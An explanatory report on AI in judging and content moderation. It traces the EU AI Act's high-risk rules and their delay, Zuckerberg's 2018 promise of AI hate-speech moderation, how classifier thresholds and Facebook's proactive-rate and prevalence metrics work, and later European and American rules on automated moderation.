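The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is exempt. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document and log how it works, and make it suitably accurate. The maker must also design it so that a person can oversee and override it. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but should not replace them.

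Under the EU's AI Act, a defendant in Loomis's position could ask for a clear explanation of AI's part in the decision, though the Act does not guarantee access to the formula. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned predictions that an individual will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits (European Commission's *AI Act*). A score that forms part of a wider assessment can still be lawful.

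The European Union's duties for high-risk systems in courts were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and to the significantly higher costs of starting on time. Models of a system already on the market by the new date may remain in use without meeting the duties until their design changes significantly, although the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

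The official reasons for the delay do not include any claim that AI would judge better than people, so the delay is not evidence that this promise influenced the EU. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to the talk of competitiveness and reduced burdens around the amendment. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the EU for delaying instead of fixing this.

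More time would be useful if the standards resolved the dispute over COMPAS. The Act requires makers to look for bias and correct it, but does not specify whether a tool should have equal false positive rates or equal predictive value across groups. Until a standard or a court ruling settles which measure applies, a company could satisfy one, fail the other and still describe its tool as fair.

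## Facebook's promise that AI would moderate content

Nobody can read everything people post on Facebook, so its owner, now called Meta, has long let software decide many cases without human review. In 2018 the software still handled hate speech badly, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told American senators that it would improve.

### What Zuckerberg told the senators

Two Senate committees questioned Zuckerberg on 10 April 2018, after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The senators also asked about Russian election interference and hate speech. The Washington Post counted about 23 references to AI in his five hours of testimony.

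In April 2018, Senator John Thune asked Zuckerberg how Facebook separated hate speech from legitimate political argument. According to the official U.S. Senate transcript, Zuckerberg replied that this was one of the hardest problems for AI because so much depends on the nuances of each language. He was optimistic that "over a 5- to 10-year period" AI tools would handle more of those nuances and flag posts more accurately. That period would end between April 2023 and April 2028. Until then, users would report posts and employees would check them, with "a higher error rate than I am happy with".

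Zuckerberg's promise was fairly modest. He predicted better flagging and did not say that software would judge speech better than people. But he gave no target error rate and no human baseline, so nobody can say exactly what would count as success by 2028. As evidence that AI already worked elsewhere, he said that 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda material Facebook took down had been flagged by its software before any person saw it. That figure doesn't count material that Facebook failed to take down.

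Senator Patrick Leahy described a post calling for the death of a Muslim journalist in Myanmar, where UN investigators had blamed Facebook for helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. Facebook's detection system missed the post, and the company removed it only after repeated complaints. Leahy asked Facebook to remove such posts within 24 hours. Zuckerberg said the company was working on it, but most of the measures he offered relied on people, including dozens more reviewers who spoke Burmese.

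When Senator Lindsey Graham asked why Congress should let Facebook regulate itself, Zuckerberg said he would welcome "the right regulation". He told Senator John Cornyn that the existing legal framework dated from a time when companies had no AI to find harmful posts. Although he used the promise of AI to ask for patience, he also said that better tools would force society to decide when companies should have to look for such posts.

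In *Zuckerberg’s New Hate Speech Plan*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2018) notes that no member of Congress seriously challenged Zuckerberg's optimism about AI moderation, and suggests that AI sounded objective and few members knew enough to question it. Talking about AI also let Zuckerberg avoid the harder subject of what counts as hate speech. He could not give his company's definition when a senator asked for it, and software can't supply one, because someone has to decide which ideas to forbid. BuzzFeed News' *Why Facebook Will Never Fully Solve Its Problems With AI* went further, arguing that the promise let Facebook abdicate responsibility.

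### Why hand the job to machines?

The practical argument for automation is scale. Zuckerberg told the senators that people posted or sent something through Facebook's services about 100 billion times a day. If only 1% of that needed checking and each check took 30 seconds, Facebook would need more than a million reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. It planned to have 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of 2018.

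Automation could also make decisions more consistent. Two reviewers may disagree about the same joke, whereas a classifier gives identical posts identical scores. Meta (2026) argues that AI helps the company apply human judgement "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, as when a software fault sent many Waymo cars past stopped school buses. If a classifier mislabels a harmless slang word as an insult, everyone who uses the word risks having posts removed.

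The strongest moral argument for moderation by software is that it could spare human reviewers the harm of spending their days watching killings, suicides and child abuse, even if it were no more accurate than they are. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

AI moderation still exposes some people to harmful posts, because people label the examples from which the software learns and check its results. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, explains that Facebook used AI to rank posts so that reviewers could concentrate on the most harmful ones. Facebook may then need fewer reviewers, but the posts they see may be worse on average.

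### From matching files to reading the rules

The oldest method recognises files that people have already judged. Software reduces an image to a string of numbers called a hash, which changes little if someone resizes the picture. PDQ, a system Facebook released in 2019, uses a hash of 256 ones and zeros. If the hash of a new upload differs from that of a banned image in about 30 digits or fewer, the software treats the two as the same picture.

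Matching is fast and accurate, but it can't recognise anything new. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The company's systems did not detect the broadcast, and the first user report arrived 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook then removed 1.5 million copies in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 reached the site, partly because people had edited or re-recorded the footage.

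Companies use classifiers to find new material. Engineers train a model on posts that people have labelled, and the model then scores each new post for how likely it is to break a rule. Facebook automatically removes posts that score above a high threshold. It may show posts with lower but still suspicious scores to fewer people or send them to a reviewer.

A company can give a large language model its written policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. The company can change a rule by rewriting the policy instead of collecting thousands of new examples. These models are also much better at using context than earlier systems. They can often distinguish someone spreading hate from someone describing abuse they have suffered, which Facebook said in 2018 its AI could not do. They still make mistakes, so the company must decide how much certainty to require before the software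 acts on a post.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose people publish a million posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. The figures below are invented, but the pattern holds for any imperfect classifier.

| Remove posts scoring above | Hateful posts removed | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 800 | 20 | 9% |
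| 0.80 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 800 | 200 | 2,000 | 71% |

At the lowest threshold, the classifier correctly leaves up 99.8% of harmless posts, but most of the posts it removes are still harmless because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones 999 to 1. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 leaves up 1,980 more harmless posts and 600 more hateful ones. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier could reduce both.

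Human reviewers can reduce this trade-off. If the software removed posts scoring above 0.95 and sent those between 0.50 and 0.95 to reviewers, the reviewers would receive 2,580 posts. If they judged all of them correctly, the company would remove 800 hateful posts and only 20 harmless ones. At a billion posts a day, this would take about 2,700 reviewers on duty instead of a million.

The right threshold for removal depends on the harm. A company might reasonably accept far more wrongful removals to stop a video of child abuse than to stop an insult.

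### Proactive rate and prevalence

For years, Facebook's main evidence of progress was its proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that its systems found before a user reported it. The early figures for hate speech come from Kantor, Rosen's *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (2018), and Facebook's timeline *Hate Speech* (2020). In November 2020, Facebook began publishing a second measure for hate speech, prevalence, which is the estimated share of content views that are of rule-breaking material. The company calculates it by having reviewers in different languages and regions label a sample of what people saw.

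| Period | Proactive rate for hate speech | Prevalence of hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2017 | 23.6% | Not published |
| January to March 2018 | 38% | Not published |
| July to September 2018 | 51.9% | Not published |
| July to September 2020 | About 95% | 0.10% to 0.11% |
| April to June 2021 | Over 97% | 0.05% |

Prevalence then fell to 0.02% by mid-2022, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022). Someone who views 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days at 0.05%, and about once every 25 days at 0.02%. These are averages, so members of a hateful group, or the people it targets, may see far more.

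### The estimates that leaked in 2021

In October 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had taken from the company. In March of that year, employees had estimated that the automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. They also estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. Haugen told senators that Facebook's AI would catch 10% to 20% of hate speech at best (Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023)).

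Those estimates seem to contradict a proactive rate of 97%, but the two have different denominators. Suppose users publish 10,000 equally popular hateful posts. Facebook removes 400, and its software found 388 of those before anyone reported them. Then

proactive rate = 388 / 400 = 97%

share of hateful posts removed = 400 / 10,000 = 4%.

If the remaining 9,600 posts account for 500 of every million views on the site, prevalence is 0.05%. All three figures are correct, but only the second shows how much of the hate speech Facebook removed.

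The proactive rate can rise even when the software has not improved. If software finds 90 of the posts a company removes and users report the other 10, the rate is 90%. If the company then makes reporting harder and removes only three posts that users reported, the rate rises to 97%, although the company removes fewer posts. The Wall Street Journal reported that something similar had happened in 2019, when Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints.

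Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president responsible for this work, replied to the leaks within hours in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that prevalence matters most because it measures what people see, and that removals are only one way to reduce it. Facebook also shows suspicious posts to fewer people, because removing everything that looks hateful would silence users who condemn hatred or describe their experience of it.

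Rosen was right to prefer prevalence, and it had halved in nine months. But the fall alone doesn't show whether AI had learned to recognise hate speech. Two months earlier, Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*, had credited it partly to changes in how Facebook ranked posts in users' feeds. Prevalence also depends on the company's own definition of hate speech, so narrowing that definition would lower it immediately.

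Outside checks have been limited. Bhatnagar and Martiny (2021), of the campaign group Media Matters, found multiple posts that seemed to break the hate speech rules, but so few examples can't refute an estimate of 0.05%. The accounting firm EY later concluded that Meta's enforcement figures for the end of 2021 were fairly stated (Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022)). EY checked the figures against Meta's own criteria and did not assess whether those criteria were good.

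### When the moderators went home

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent most of their moderators home because of the pandemic, an unplanned test of moderation with far fewer people. Many moderators could not review sensitive material at home, and the companies relied more on software.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
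| YouTube: removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 (25% of appeals) | 161,000 (49% of appeals) |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million posts | 22.5 million posts |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million posts | 0.9 million posts |
| Instagram: action on child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million posts | 0.5 million posts |

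YouTube chose to remove too much, saying it had accepted lower accuracy to catch as much harmful material as possible. Removals of suspected violent extremism and content harmful to children more than tripled. The results are therefore mainly evidence of what a lower threshold for removal does, and a company with different priorities could have used the same software to remove less.

No one can calculate YouTube's overall error rate from the appeals, because uploaders appealed only about 3% of removals, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. By YouTube's own judgement, at least 161,000 removals, or 1.4% of the total, were mistakes, but the true number could be much higher.

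The amount of hate speech Facebook acted on more than doubled, partly because the company had improved its software for English, Spanish and Burmese. The amount of content about suicide and child exploitation it acted on fell by about half, because Facebook relied heavily on human reviewers in those areas. Besides judging individual posts, reviewers supplied the confirmed examples that software used to find copies, so without reviewers the software had fewer examples to work from.

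Facebook had too few reviewers in those months to always offer appeals, so its reinstatement figures don't show how accurate its moderation was. Appeals were one of the main ways to discover mistakes, and they became less available while software was making more of the decisions.

### Meta's retreat in January 2025

By late 2024, Meta was worried mainly about removing too much. In December it admitted that its "error rates are too high" and that it too often took down harmless content (The National News Desk's *Meta says it’s moderating too harshly* (2024)). It later estimated that one or two of every ten removals that month may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks (Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025)). Since it was removing millions of items a day, it may have been making hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily.

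In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) announced on 7 January that Meta's automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would usually wait for a user's report. It would also require more confidence before removing anything. He acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

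In terms of the earlier example, Meta moved from a low threshold towards a high one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and hoped the lighter rules would cover more than contested American political topics (EFF (2025)). Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* called the return to user reports "anachronistic". In 2018 Zuckerberg had described the same reliance on reports as a weakness that AI would fix.

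Meta probably had political reasons for the change as well as concerns about accuracy. Donald Trump was about to return to office, and his supporters had long accused Meta of censoring conservatives. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme at the same time, and rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some previously banned attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people.

Meta says it halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and that bullying and harassment rose slightly. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March. Facebook also removed far fewer hateful posts, but fewer posts counted as violations under the new rules.

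Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. Meta's figures don't measure that, because they count leaving up a post that drives someone off the site the same as wrongly deleting a joke.

### Replacing moderators in 2026

A year later, in March 2026, Meta announced that it would expand automation again, relying less on outside contractors and more on newer AI over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools use large language models. Meta said that in early tests the tools caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

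Progress was faster than that timetable implied. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests once handled by people. The human share could fall by more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, and total savings could reach billions of dollars a year (凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026)). The plan covers advertisements as well as posts (The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026)).

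This may be consistent with Meta's retreat in 2025, when it reduced how much it searched for minor violations. It is now changing who judges the posts it does examine, and newer models may well judge them better than a contractor who makes thousands of quick decisions a day.

Meta's 2026 promise is also more specific than Zuckerberg's in 2018. The company says it will deploy each system only after that system has "consistently" performed better than current methods, which gives a human baseline. But Meta has not published the tests, the pass mark or the error rates for most kinds of content. The baseline is also low because the contractors work in a hurry, so a fairer test would include reviewers with more time.

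### Accuracy in different languages

Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. But a system can cover a language without accurately judging the posts written in it. Rosen wrote in 2018 that Facebook often lacked enough training data in less widely used languages. Language models reduce this problem because they apply some of what they learn in one language to others, but they too were trained on far more English than Burmese.

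The best outside evidence concerns older software. In 2022, BSR, a consultancy hired by Meta, reviewed how the company moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. A single accuracy figure for all languages would hide such a gap, much as COMPAS's overall accuracy hid different error rates for Black and white defendants.

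To test the new systems, Meta could take a random sample of posts in each language and ask native speakers who know the region to label them without seeing the AI's decision. The sample would have to include posts the AI left alone, because any violations it missed would be among them.

### Germany sets deadlines

By the time Zuckerberg testified, Germany had already passed a law because an earlier promise had failed. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed to review most reports of illegal hate speech in Germany within 24 hours. When government-funded monitors tested them in early 2017, YouTube deleted 90% of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The government used these results to justify the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which parliament passed that June.

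NetzDG gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal posts, and generally seven days to remove other illegal posts, with fines of up to €50 million. It did not require platforms to search for illegal posts, so a company could comply using only human moderators. Critics worried that the deadlines would lead companies to delete lawful posts, since the law punished them for failing to remove illegal posts but not for removing too much.

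### The EU debates compulsory filters

The European Commission came closer to requiring automation in September 2018, when it proposed a regulation on terrorist content that would let authorities order a platform to take proactive measures, including automated detection. The proposal assumed that such tools worked well enough to put into law. The Commission had already recommended automated detection in March, before Zuckerberg testified, so his testimony can't have started this. But companies' claims of success, such as Facebook's 99% figure, made the idea more plausible.

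The European Parliament resisted, and the final regulation, which has applied since June 2022, bars authorities from requiring companies to use automated tools. But it gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, and platforms that authorities find to be exposed to such content must also take their own measures against it. A large platform would struggle to do this without software, so in practice the law still relies on automation.

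### Did the promise delay American rules?

Congress passed no general law on hate speech after the 2018 hearing, but Facebook's promise of AI moderation is a weak explanation for this. The First Amendment protects most hate speech from government bans, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has shielded platforms from most liability for users' posts since 1996. Congress did pass a narrower law that removed part of the Section 230 protection for sex trafficking, and President Trump signed it the day after Zuckerberg's Senate appearance.

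At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Disinformation Nation* (2021), Zuckerberg proposed a rule based on automation, under which large platforms would keep their legal immunity only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. A platform with such systems would not be liable for individual posts they missed. Facebook already had them, while a smaller rival might have had to buy or build them, so the rule could have protected Facebook from competition as well as from lawsuits. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

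The Take It Down Act of 2025 relies on automation for a task that software does well. Within 48 hours of a valid request, platforms must remove an intimate image published without consent and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Hash matching makes it practical to find those copies. The law doesn't depend on AI understanding context, because the person in the picture has already identified the image.

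### Automation under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and has largely replaced NetzDG. It accepts that platforms use automation and provides for supervision of that use. It forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' posts, but it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, which in practice encourages automated detection.

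The DSA also requires information that Facebook's proactive rate did not provide. When a platform removes a post, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation. It must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated systems, and the largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Platforms calculate the indicators themselves, so outsiders need samples of the decisions to check the figures.

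In Europe, users can challenge a removal, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Qualified staff must supervise the process, which limits how far Meta can replace people there, whatever its models can do. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made it too hard for users to report illegal content and to appeal effectively. If a company relies on users to report lesser violations and catch its software's mistakes, they need working tools that are easy to find.
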